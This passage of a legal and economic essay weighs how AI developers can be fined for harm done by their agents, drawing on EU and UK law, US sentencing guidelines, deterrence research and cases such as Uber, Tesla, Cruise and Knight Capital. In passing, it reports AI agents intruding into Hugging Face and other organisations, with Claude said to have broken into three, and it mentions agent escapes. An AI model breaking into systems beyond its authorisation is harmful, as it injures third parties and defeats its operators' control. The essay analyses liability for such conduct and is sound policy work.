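If the Commission gets past these objections, it probably won't have to identify the careless employee. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled a similar question about data protection in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21) in December 2023. Deutsche Wohnen, a German landlord, had kept tenants' personal data, such as payslips and bank statements, in an archive that could not delete data the company no longer needed. Berlin's data protection authority fined it about €14.4 million. A Berlin court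 ended the case because German law allowed such a fine only if the authority attributed the violation to an identified person, such as a manager.

The Court of Justice held that EU data protection law does not allow that requirement. A company is liable for violations by its managers and by anyone else acting in the course of its business and on its behalf. The authority does not have to name that person or show that management knew about the violation.

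But the Court rejected strict liability. An authority must show that the company violated the law intentionally or negligently. It can do so by showing that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it actually realised that it was breaking the law. A landlord that designs an archive with no way to delete anything, for instance, would have trouble arguing that it kept the data by accident.

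The AI Act uses the same words, "intentionally or negligently", so the Court would probably read it the same way. In a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, where different people may have handled the warnings and the monitoring software, the Commission could then treat their combined failures as carelessness by the company without deciding which team was to blame. It would still have to prove that a careful developer would have done better.

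### When a fine counts as punishment

Calling a fine "administrative" does not settle whether the company gets the protections of a criminal trial. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK and every EU member state, judges apply a test from *Engel v Netherlands* (1976), a case about soldiers disciplined by the Dutch army. They consider:

1. whether national law classifies the offence as criminal;
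2. the nature of the offence, including whether the rule applies generally and whether its penalty is meant to punish and deter;
3. the nature and severity of the penalty that the defendant risked.

Either the second or the third criterion can be enough on its own. In *Jussila v Finland* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights treated a tax surcharge of about €300 as criminal because it was meant to punish and deter. A fine of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover would almost certainly count as criminal too. An order to withdraw a dangerous model probably would not, because its purpose is to prevent harm.

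If a fine is criminal in this sense, the company is presumed innocent and has a right to a fair hearing, time to prepare a defence and a ruling by an independent court. The authority also cannot apply a new penalty to conduct that predates it, so the date of 2 August matters. These protections do not always apply as strictly as in a murder trial. In *Menarini v Italy* (2011), the human rights court allowed a competition authority to investigate a drug company and fine it €6 million, because judges could then review the whole decision. The AI Act gives the Court of Justice full power to cancel, reduce or increase the Commission's fines.

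Companies also have a limited right to silence. EU judges have held since 1989 that the Commission can make a company hand over documents and answer factual questions, but cannot force it to admit an infringement. The AI Office could therefore ask OpenAI when its staff saw the June alert, but could not make the company say they had been negligent.

Even when a penalty counts as criminal under the *Engel* test, a regulator does not necessarily have to prove a guilty mind. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), a man collected a trunk at a Paris airport with cannabis hidden inside. The court accepted that countries may sometimes punish an act without proof of intention or negligence, provided any presumption against the defendant stays within reasonable limits. The AI Act's negligence requirement therefore comes from the Act itself.

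American law gives defendants fewer of these protections in civil penalty cases. Since *Hudson v. United States* (1997), courts have generally accepted a legislature's decision to call a penalty civil unless very clear proof shows that it is really criminal.

### Punishing a company twice

Courts also use the *Engel* test to decide when Europe's ban on double punishment applies. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, nobody can be tried or punished again for an offence after a final conviction or acquittal anywhere in the EU. Judges compare the facts rather than the names of the offences, so two regulators cannot avoid the ban just by using different statutes.

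Volkswagen benefited from this rule after it cheated on diesel emissions tests. Italy's consumer regulator fined it €5 million in 2016, and Volkswagen appealed. German prosecutors fined it €1 billion in 2018, and Volkswagen accepted, so the German case became final first. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the Italian fine was criminal in nature despite its administrative label. It held that the Charter prevented Italy from keeping the fine if both fines concerned the same facts, unless the two countries had coordinated their cases closely enough.

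The ban has exceptions. In *bpost* (2022), a case about a Belgian postal company's discounts, the Court allowed two authorities to punish the same conduct if clear rules make this foreseeable, the authorities coordinate their cases and bring them close together in time, and the total penalty is no harsher than the offence deserves. The human rights court had taken a similar approach in *A and B v Norway* (2016), where taxpayers faced both a surcharge and a prosecution. A data protection authority and the AI Office could therefore both fine a developer for one intrusion, but they would need to coordinate. They would have more freedom if one fine was for taking personal data and the other for misleading the AI Office, because the fines would then rest on different facts.

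None of this prevents California, Alabama and the European Commission from each penalising OpenAI for the same attack. The Charter's ban does not cover penalties imposed outside the EU. The US constitutional ban on double jeopardy does not usually cover civil penalties, and even in criminal cases two states can punish the same act. An American judge could take earlier penalties into account when setting a new one, but does not have to subtract them. Neither system treats compensation as punishment, so paying a fine would not protect OpenAI from a damages claim by Hugging Face.

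## Do fines scaled to turnover deter companies?

The basic civil penalty in California's suit is $2,500 a violation, whether the defendant is a small shop or OpenAI. European, British and Australian lawmakers have instead let the maximum fine rise with a company's annual revenue, or turnover. These fines probably deter companies to some extent, but authorities seldom impose anything near the maximum. Studies of other industries also suggest that a company's chance of being caught matters at least as much as the size of the fine. And revenue is a poor guide to how much harm an AI developer can do.

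### How the maximum grows

Most of these laws set a percentage of turnover and a fixed sum, and the maximum fine is whichever is higher. Lawyers sometimes call the fixed sum a floor, but it is a floor under the maximum, and an authority may fine a company far less. For companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the formula in the EU's AI Act is

maximum fine = the higher of 3% × worldwide turnover and €15 million

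A developer with a turnover of €20 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €600 million. For a developer with a turnover of €50 million, 3% would be €1.5 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 30% of its annual turnover. The 3% figure reaches €15 million at a turnover of €500 million.

| Law | Percentage | Fixed sum | Turnover that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model providers | 3% | €15 million | Worldwide, previous financial year |
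| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | 7% | €35 million | Worldwide, previous financial year |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), serious violations | 4% | €20 million | Worldwide, whole group, previous financial year |
| EU competition law | 10% | None | Worldwide, whole group, previous business year |
| UK Online Safety Act | 10% | £18 million | Worldwide, but only from relevant parts of regulated services |
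| Australian Consumer Law | 30%, if the court cannot value the benefit | A$100 million, or three times the benefit if that is higher | Adjusted Australian turnover while the breach lasted |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* also lists a lower tier, of 1% or €7.5 million, for misleading the authorities that supervise other AI systems. The ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, confirms that the fixed sum there is A$100 million for conduct on or after 28 March 2026, up from A$50 million. Johnson Winter Slattery (2026) calculate that the maximum for consumer law breaches has risen nearly a hundredfold in eight years. Judges use the 30% figure only when they cannot work out what the company gained, according to the explanatory memorandum quoted in Australian Competition Law's *Increased penalties under CCA*.

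The actual fine depends on what the company did. Under the AI Act, the European Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. Data protection authorities consider more factors, including whether the violation was deliberate, what the company did to limit the damage, how well it cooperated and what it gained. Under ACCC (2023) guidelines, the Australian regulator also uses the maximum penalty, along with the gain and the harm, as a "numerical guide" to the penalty it asks a court to impose.

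### Whose turnover counts?

A large group could try to keep its fines low by putting a risky business into a small subsidiary. EU competition law deals with this by looking at the "undertaking", meaning the whole economic unit, however many companies it contains. A parent belongs to the same undertaking as its subsidiary if the parent has decisive influence over the subsidiary, and judges presume this influence when the parent owns all the shares.

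In 2025 the EU's highest court confirmed that the same approach applies to data protection fines. The case concerned ILVA, a Danish furniture chain accused of mishandling the stored data of at least 350,000 former customers. ILVA's turnover was about €241 million and its group's was €881 million. Prosecutors asked for a fine of about €201,000, based partly on the group's turnover. The trial court in Aarhus found that ILVA had only been negligent, refused to count the rest of the group's turnover and fined the company about €13,400.

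The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (cinquième chambre)* (2025) sided with the prosecutors on turnover but treated the maximum fine and the actual fine as separate questions. The whole undertaking's turnover determines the maximum. On the figures above, the maximum would be about €35 million for the group, because 4% of €881 million is more than €20 million, and the fixed €20 million for ILVA alone. Since the prosecutors wanted about 1% of the lower figure, the choice of maximum hardly mattered in practice. The group was more relevant to the actual fine, because the Court said that a fine can only be dissuasive if it takes account of the recipient's real economic capacity, including whether it is part of a larger undertaking.

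Pingen (2025), in *ECJ*, suggests that the ruling could set a precedent for the AI Act. That seems likely but not certain. A GDPR recital directs authorities to read "undertaking" as competition lawyers do, whereas the AI Act's article on model providers refers only to the provider and "their" turnover. Suppose Google's parent, Alphabet, put its models into a subsidiary with €100 million in revenue. The maximum fine would be €15 million if only the subsidiary's revenue counted, but about $12 billion if the whole group's did, since the group had more than $400 billion in revenue in 2025.

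A minority investor's revenue would normally be left out when calculating the maximum fine. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, but Microsoft's revenue would not raise OpenAI's maximum fine unless Microsoft had decisive influence over OpenAI.

### American fines for convicted companies

US federal criminal law does not base maximum fines on turnover. A court can fine a company up to $500,000 for each felony or, as the US Department of Justice (2024) explains, up to twice the gross gain or twice the gross loss from the offence if either is greater. A judge need not use the alternative if it would make sentencing too long or complicated. If an intrusion cost its victims $10 million, the limit would be $20 million whether the defendant was a start-up or Alphabet. Prosecutors who want the higher limit must prove the gain or loss to a jury, following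 the Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *Southern Union*.

Judges then consult advisory sentencing guidelines. Under the US Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), the base fine is normally the largest of an amount from a table, the company's gain and the victims' loss. But the loss counts only to the extent that the company caused it "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly". If nobody was worse than careless, the victims' loss could not set the base fine directly, though it might still increase the amount from the table.

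The judge multiplies the base fine by a factor set by a culpability score, which starts at five points. The score rises if senior staff took part in the offence, condoned it or wilfully ignored it, and falls if the company had an effective compliance programme or reported itself promptly. The examples below assume a company with 1,000 employees that recklessly caused a $10 million loss, gained less than that and was convicted on one count.

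| Circumstances | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior executive condoned the offence | 9 | 1.8 to 3.6 | $18 million to $20 million, the legal maximum |
| No senior involvement and no credit | 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $10 million to $20 million |
| No senior involvement, an effective compliance programme, and prompt reporting with full cooperation | −3 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $0.5 million to $2 million |

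The fine for the same loss can thus be $500,000 or $20 million, depending on how the company behaved before and after the offence. This gives companies a better reason to look for problems and report them than a fine set as a percentage of turnover does, although European authorities can also reward cooperation. These fines require a conviction, which the Hugging Face facts would probably not support.

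The US Sentencing Commission's guidelines for companies date from 1991. Before then, according to the Commission, courts commonly imposed trivial fines or none. In 1989 the median fine for a convicted organisation was $30,000, and the most common amount was zero. A few very large fines raised the average to $175,971.

### How large does a fine have to be?

Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people weigh what they gain from an offence against the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, applied similar reasoning to companies that sometimes escape liability. To make a company take the full harm into account, the total it pays when caught must be

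payment = harm ÷ chance of being caught and made to pay

If an intrusion does €10 million of harm and the company has a 25% chance of being caught, the company should pay €40 million if it is caught. It would then pay €10 million on average, which equals the harm it did.

For a developer with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine under the AI Act is €30 million, which reduces its expected payment to €7.5 million. If it could prevent the intrusion for €9 million, doing so would be worthwhile for society because it would avoid €10 million of harm. But a company that thought only about money would save €1.5 million by not preventing it.

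Other payments can close the gap. If the developer also had to compensate its victims whenever it was caught, damages would supply €10 million of the €40 million, and a €30 million fine would be just enough. But not every victim can or will sue, as the Hugging Face example shows, and courts refuse compensation for many financial losses.

Nobody knows how likely a company is to be caught when its AI agents do harm. The chance may be low, since at least two of the three organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing. If it were 5%, deterring the same €10 million of harm would require a fine of €200 million, which the AI Act allows only for a developer with a turnover of at least €6.7 billion.

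Becker also concluded that a government could save money by catching few offenders and fining them heavily, because collecting a fine costs little whereas investigators are expensive. A cap makes this impossible, because once fines reach the legal maximum, the government can increase deterrence only by catching more offenders, which is expensive. Ofcom's *Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Accounts* (2026) show that the British communications regulator retained £88.7 million of radio-spectrum receipts in the year to March 2026 for its work on online safety and video platforms.

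An authority could also base the fine on the company's gain instead of the victims' harm. If a developer saved €2 million by leaving out its monitoring and had a 25% chance of being caught, any fine above €8 million would make the omission unprofitable on average. Australia's maximum of three times the benefit follows this logic, and it is high enough whenever the chance of being caught is better than one in three. K&L Gates' *Significant Changes for Australian Competition and Consumer Laws* (2026) quotes the government's aim of reducing "the financial benefits and incentives" for breaking the law. However, the gain from releasing a model before a rival does may be vast and very hard to calculate, which weakens this approach.

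Fines can also be too high. If a developer were fined €200 million each time its AI caused €10 million of harm, however careful it had been, it might abandon useful products. This risk is smaller where only careless companies are fined, as under the AI Act, because a company can avoid the fine by taking care. But the risk remains when nobody can say in advance what a regulator will regard as careful, as was roughly the case for hacking tests in July 2026.

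### Why should a bigger company pay more?

Polinsky and Shavell's formula does not depend on a company's size. If a start-up's agent and Google's agent each do €10 million of harm, and each has a one-in-four chance of being caught, each company should pay €40 million. Polinsky and Shavell argued that courts should generally ignore a company's wealth when they set punitive damages.

Scaling fines to turnover is easier to justify as a way to get managers' attention than as a way to make fines hurt large and small companies equally. A board that oversees €20 billion of revenue may never discuss a €10 million fine, and the people who could fix the problem may not even hear about it. Supporters often make the argument about equal hardship, by analogy with Finland, which bases speeding fines on income so that a rich driver feels the penalty as much as a poor one. The analogy is weak for companies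 because losing €1,000 hurts a poor person more only in that she may have to go without necessities. A company has no necessities, and a €10 million fine costs its shareholders €10 million whatever its size.

A company's size can also be a rough proxy for its gain. A company that misleads its customers about safety earns more from the lie if it has 100 million customers than if it has 10,000. The European Commission applies this idea in competition law by starting with the company's sales of the goods affected by the cartel, multiplying by the number of years, and using total turnover mainly as a limit. The proxy works much less well for the attack on Hugging Face, which would have been just as useless to OpenAI if the company had been ten times larger.

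I think most regulators would say that the most convincing defence of scaling fines to turnover is practical. A company's turnover is easy to look up, unlike the harm from an unlawful database or from a test that could have ended in disaster but didn't. Where harm rises roughly with the number of customers, a percentage of revenue is a tolerable substitute for measuring it. That relationship can fail for AI agents, because a company with a handful of customers can run an agent that attacks thousands of strangers.

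### Why revenue describes AI developers badly

OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13 billion in 2025. A maximum fine of 3% of turnover would therefore have risen from $111 million to $390 million, even if the company's conduct had not changed. If the AI Act follows competition law, the maximum will be based on turnover in the year before the decision. A slow investigation would then raise the maximum for a fast-growing developer and lower it for a shrinking one.

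The company also reported an operating loss of $7.8 billion in the first half of 2025, on revenue of $4.3 billion. An authority can still base a fine on turnover in such a case, whereas a fine based on profit would be zero. But a percentage of turnover affects companies very unevenly. A fine of 3% takes 60% of the annual profit of a company with a 5% margin, and less than a tenth for one with a 40% margin. If a developer has no profits, its investors pay the fine, and they may regard $390 million as a modest addition to losses they had already agreed to fund.

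Those investors care mostly about the future. They valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in October 2025, and the maximum fine of $390 million is less than 0.1% of that. If skipping a precaution raised the company's expected value by 1%, shareholders would gain $5 billion, nearly 13 times the maximum fine. A developer whose value depends on trust could lose far more from a scandal than from the fine, but the law has no control over that.

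Companies with little or no revenue are even harder to deter with fines scaled to turnover. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, an AI laboratory, at about $32 billion in April 2025, when it had nothing to sell. If a laboratory like that put its first model on the European market, it would face a maximum fine of €15 million. The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* partly addresses this problem for new companies by having the regulator estimate a company's likely revenue if its first accounting period has not ended. This would help with a start-up that was about to earn a lot, but not with one that planned to earn nothing for years.

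The fixed sum can ruin an ordinary small firm. A start-up with €2 million in revenue that provides a general-purpose model risks a fine of up to €15 million, more than seven years' revenue. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* notes that under the Act's main penalty article, small firms and start-ups face the lower of the fixed sum and the share of turnover. The same start-up would therefore risk only €60,000 for breaching many of the duties on high-risk systems. The article on model providers has no such rule, so the start-up's main protection is the requirement that fines be proportionate.

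Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may earn nothing from them. Thousands of other companies can run copies, but their revenue doesn't count towards the developer's maximum fine. A conglomerate that gives away a model could face a fine based on its revenue from other products, while a university spin-off that releases an equally dangerous model would face no more than the fixed sum.

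A model that a company uses only internally has no sales of its own either. If the AI Act applies to the model, though, all the provider's turnover counts. British rules are narrower. Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) explains that Parliament did not define the relevant revenue. Ofcom decided to count only revenue from the relevant parts of regulated services, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025). A supermarket with an online forum would not have its grocery sales counted. If lawmakers copied that definition for AI, a company could run its most dangerous model in-house and have no relevant revenue.

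### How close do fines come to the maximum?

The table compares some actual fines with the maximum. The figures for Meta and Google are estimates from their published revenue.

| Fine | Amount | Maximum | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, EU competition law, 2018 | €4.34 billion | About €9.8 billion | 44% |
| Meta, GDPR, 2023 | €1.2 billion | About €4.4 billion | 27% |
| 8579 LLC, UK Online Safety Act, 2026 | £1.35 million | At least £18 million | At most 7.5% |
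| ILVA, GDPR, at its first trial in 2021 | €13,400 | At least €20 million | Less than 0.1% |

Google's fine was for restrictions on makers of Android phones, and a court reduced it to about €4.1 billion in 2022. Meta's was for sending Europeans' data to the United States. These are among the largest fines imposed under the two laws, so they are weak evidence about ordinary cases. According to the European Commission's statistics, more than half of the cartel members it has fined under its 2006 guidelines paid less than 1% of their turnover.

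The British fine went to an operator of pornographic websites that had failed to check users' ages. Antoniou (2026), in *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement*, describes it as the highest so far in that line of cases. Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA* suggests that fines had stayed far below the maximum partly because Ofcom had not yet fined a household name.

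A fine can be far below the maximum and still be large enough, because lawmakers set maximums for the worst cases, which are more serious than a furniture shop keeping old customer records. The fine should be compared with the harm divided by the chance of being caught, but authorities rarely know either number.

Regulators may not collect all the fines they impose. Between April 2025 and June 2026, Ofcom imposed £6.1 million in Online Safety Act penalties on nine companies that were based abroad or did not say where they were based, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026). It refused to say how much they had paid. Its accounts show that it received £1.1 million in online safety penalties from all companies in the year to March 2026. Much of that may have come from a £1.05 million fine imposed on the operator of OnlyFans under older rules, just before the year began. Ofcom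 collected £21 million from the postal sector in the same year, because postal operators cannot easily leave the country. The largest AI developers would probably pay, because they have customers and offices in Europe that they would not want to lose. A small foreign laboratory that publishes a model online might ignore a fine.

### Do fines change what companies do?

No study has yet measured how AI developers respond to fines, so the evidence comes from other fields. Much of the research on data protection looks at share prices. Ford and colleagues, in *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, examined 25 announcements of fines, mostly against listed European companies. They compared each company's share price with the price predicted from the wider market's movements, and found an average loss of about 1% within three days. In nearly every case, the loss of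 market value was far greater than the fine. This gives companies a reason to care about even small fines, but the sample is small, and a fall in share price does not show that the companies handled data more carefully afterwards.

In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied British financial firms punished for misconduct. They separated the fine and any compensation from the rest of the fall in the share price, which they attributed to lost reputation. The reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, but there was no such loss when it had hurt third parties. Customers avoid a firm that cheats them, but may not mind much if it harms somebody else. Hugging Face was a third party, so a fine for an attack like that might have to provide more of the deterrence.

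Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, used the dates of cartels that the European Commission had uncovered to estimate that a cartel had at most about a 13% chance of being detected in any given year. At 13%, the formula above would call for a payment of about €77 million for €10 million of harm confined to one year. Connor and Lande (2012), in *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy*, added up American fines, damages and prison terms and concluded that they came to only 9% to 21% of what deterrence required. But Allain, Boyer, Kotchoni and colleagues (2015), in *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?*, took into account that a cartel's members can reconsider each year whether to continue, and found that many EU fines were already large enough to deter cartels.

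Better detection seems to have deterred many cartels. In 1993 the US Justice Department began to guarantee immunity to the first cartel member to confess, provided it was not already under investigation. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied how many cartels the department uncovered between 1985 and 2005. The number rose just after the change and then fell below its earlier level, as one would expect if the department was catching more cartels and companies were forming fewer. Using a model, he estimated that detection rose by about 62% and the formation of new cartels fell by about 59%. These estimates depend on the model because he could not observe undetected cartels.

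Fairly ordinary fines can deter violations when detection is almost certain. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills, which have to measure their own discharges and report them regularly. After one additional fine in a state, the state's violation rate fell by about two thirds over the next year. Almost all of the effect came from mills that had not been fined themselves but had seen that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

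EU judges also consider this wider audience when they review cartel fines. According to IEU Monitoring (2024), the Court of Justice said in a case about makers of reinforcing steel that a fine's deterrent effect is not limited to preventing a repeat of the particular cartel.

Systematic reviews, which gather every study that meets set criteria, provide less encouraging evidence on punishment alone. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2016) pooled the results of 58 studies of corporate crime and found no consistent deterrent effect from new laws or punitive sanctions alone, but a significant one where regulators combined several methods, such as inspections, penalties and education. The studies varied greatly in quality and in what they counted as an offence. A review of workplace safety by Tompa and colleagues (2016) found strong evidence that inspections leading to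 penalties reduce injuries, but little evidence that inspections without penalties do.

Outsiders regularly checked the paper mills and the workplaces, but AI laboratories mostly lack such checks. Raising the AI Act's maximum fine from 3% to 6% of turnover would double the expected fine only for companies whose fines are limited by the maximum. Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 20%, for example by requiring developers to monitor their agents and report escapes, would double the expected fine for every company.

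### When the fine falls on workers and creditors

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"* (1981) that a company's wealth limits how well fines can deter it. Suppose a company worth $10 million can make $1 million from a crime. If its chance of being caught is below 10%, only a fine of more than $10 million would deter it, and it could not pay that much. Coffee called this the deterrence trap. A similar problem arises when damages exceed a defendant's assets, but a low chance of detection can create the trap even when the harm is modest.

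His other objection is that a huge fine can mostly hurt people who had no say in the offence. A company that has to pay one may dismiss workers, default on its loans or raise its prices, and the managers who did have a say may have left with their bonuses. Shareholders also lose, but they at least chose to invest and took a share of the gains.

American judges can avoid the worst of this by reducing fines. The sentencing guidelines let them do so to avoid substantially jeopardising a company's survival, and require it if the fine would stop the company from compensating its victims. This protects workers and creditors, but it also gives the most fragile companies the least to fear from fines. A loss-making AI developer that depends on its next round of funding could make a plausible case for a reduction.

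Turnover caps offer similar protection, at least to large companies. A fine of 3% of a year's revenue hurts a company but seldom puts it out of business. Coffee's objection therefore matters less for the AI Act's fines than for those the deterrence formula would sometimes require. This also explains why lawmakers might sensibly choose a cap too low to deter every violation.

Coffee proposed an equity fine as an alternative. The company would issue new shares and give them to a fund for victims, which could sell them later. Existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company, but the company would keep its cash and could still pay its staff and debts. Equity fines are well suited to AI developers because their shares are worth much more than their revenue. An equity fine of 1% of a company valued at $500 billion would be worth about $5 billion, whereas a fine of 3% of $13 billion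 in turnover would be $390 million. Many employees of AI companies own shares, so they would lose some of their wealth but not their jobs.

If a private company paid a fine in shares, the shares would be hard to value and sell, and their price could collapse before the victims were paid. A government fund that held a large stake in an AI developer would also profit from the developer's success, which would give the state a conflict of interest as its regulator.

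## Which remedies were used when earlier automated systems did harm?

The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack have barely begun, but courts and regulators have already dealt with harm done by older automated systems. Five well-known cases involve a self-driving test car, a driver-assistance system, a robotaxi, a trading program and a government debt-collection scheme. Prosecutors criminally charged only one of the five organisations, over a misleading accident report rather than the accident itself.

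### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. In the six seconds before the crash, the self-driving system classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, WJCT reports. Uber had disabled the automatic emergency braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior" and relied on Vasquez to intervene, according to Fortune (2019), but the system had no way to alert Vasquez when she needed to do so.

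Vasquez was looking down. According to a police report described by Jones Day (2019), she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to it.

A year after the crash, Yavapai County prosecutor Sheila Polk decided not to charge Uber. She had taken over the case because of a potential conflict of interest in the county where Herzberg died (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Polk wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons.

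Arizona's law on corporate crime may explain her decision. Under the federal rule of respondeat superior, Uber could have been liable for a crime that Vasquez committed at work. But for most felonies, Arizona's statute requires that the directors or a senior manager took part in the offence, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it. A prosecutor would have had to trace the disabled braking, or the decision to put one operator in each car instead of two, to somebody senior. The prosecutor would then have had to show that it was a gross departure from reasonable care. A manager at Uber had emailed executives about the cars' safety record days before the crash. That email would have helped to show awareness of a risk, but Polk evidently did not think the evidence as a whole was enough.

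Motor Authority notes that federal crash investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the main cause. They also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators, who tend to lose concentration when a machine does nearly all the driving. But the investigators could only make recommendations, and no regulator appears to have fined Uber.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Shepardson. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, LAist reports. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash for an undisclosed sum. It closed its Arizona test programme and sold its self-driving business in 2020.

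### Tesla and its drivers

Prosecutors in Los Angeles also charged a driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, but did not charge Tesla, which made his car. In December 2019 the car left a motorway with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, ran a red light at 74 miles an hour and killed two people in another car. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver is supposed to stay alert. Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation and later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution.

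A civil case in Florida ended very differently for the company. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

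In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to CBT News, the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement, about a quarter of what the jury awarded.

Tesla blamed only the driver, McGee. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing the company makes no sense when the jury found the driver mainly responsible. But a defendant's share of the responsibility and how badly it behaved are separate questions. A jury could find a bar less responsible for a crash than the drunk driver, and still think the bar deserved punishment for serving him ten whiskies while he was holding his car keys.

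Disputing the size of the punitive award looks more promising for Tesla. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeal court to cancel the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技 (2026), a Chinese technology news site. Tesla's share of the compensation is $42.6 million, a third of the total losses of about $129 million. A limit based on Tesla's share would be about $128 million and would cut the punitive award by $72 million, but a limit based on the total would be $387 million and would not reduce the award.

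In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, listed the appeal as pending, and no ruling had been reported by early December. The Chamber objects to a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". The tugboat owner who had no working radios lost with a similar argument in the 1930s.

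Regulators have mostly tried to change the product. After a federal investigation of crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023 and updated their software to give drivers more warnings. California's motor vehicle department later threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars because it considered the name "Autopilot" misleading. The department dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using the name in its marketing there.

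### Cruise and the missing detail

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes what Cruise told NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. On a video call the next morning, employees summarised the accident without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the accident, but a technical fault kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that also omitted the dragging. It gave NHTSA the full video the same day but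 never corrected the report, even when it filed another report ten days after the accident.

The criminal case concerned only the report. In November 2024, prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. That crime requires a guilty mind, which was much easier to show here than in the Uber case. A law firm hired by Cruise found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators. Cruise admitted the offence, though it might have argued that handing over the video showed it was not trying to hide what was on it. It signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors will drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms for three years.

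Cruise's penalties for what it told the authorities came to about $2.1 million:

- a criminal fine of $500,000, along with a safety compliance programme and annual reports to prosecutors;
- a civil penalty of $1.5 million from NHTSA for incomplete reports, which *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) dates to September 2024;
- a penalty of $112,500 from California's utilities regulator for withholding information.

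No authority fined Cruise for the collision or the dragging. E&E News' *Cruise pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident* points out that Cruise's car did not cause the original accident. Cruise reportedly paid the victim between $8 million and $12 million, and it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash.

The most damaging sanction was California's suspension of Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident. The state said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped operating nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

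An AI developer could face the same kind of liability. Even if nobody at the company had the state of mind needed for a hacking offence, an employee who knowingly lied to federal investigators about the hack would commit a separate crime, and the company could also be guilty of it under respondeat superior.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American firm that bought and sold shares for other brokers. In the summer of 2012, one of its technicians copied new trading software to the firm's servers but missed one, and nobody checked the work, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. That server still held an old program that Knight had not used for years. When the market opened on 1 August, the new orders accidentally activated the old program.

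The old program could not detect when it had bought or sold enough. In 45 minutes Knight sent more than 4 million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 from customers. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others, according to the official order quoted by Courthouse News. Staff trying to fix the fault removed the new software from the servers where it worked, which started the old program on those as well. Knight lost more than $460 million.

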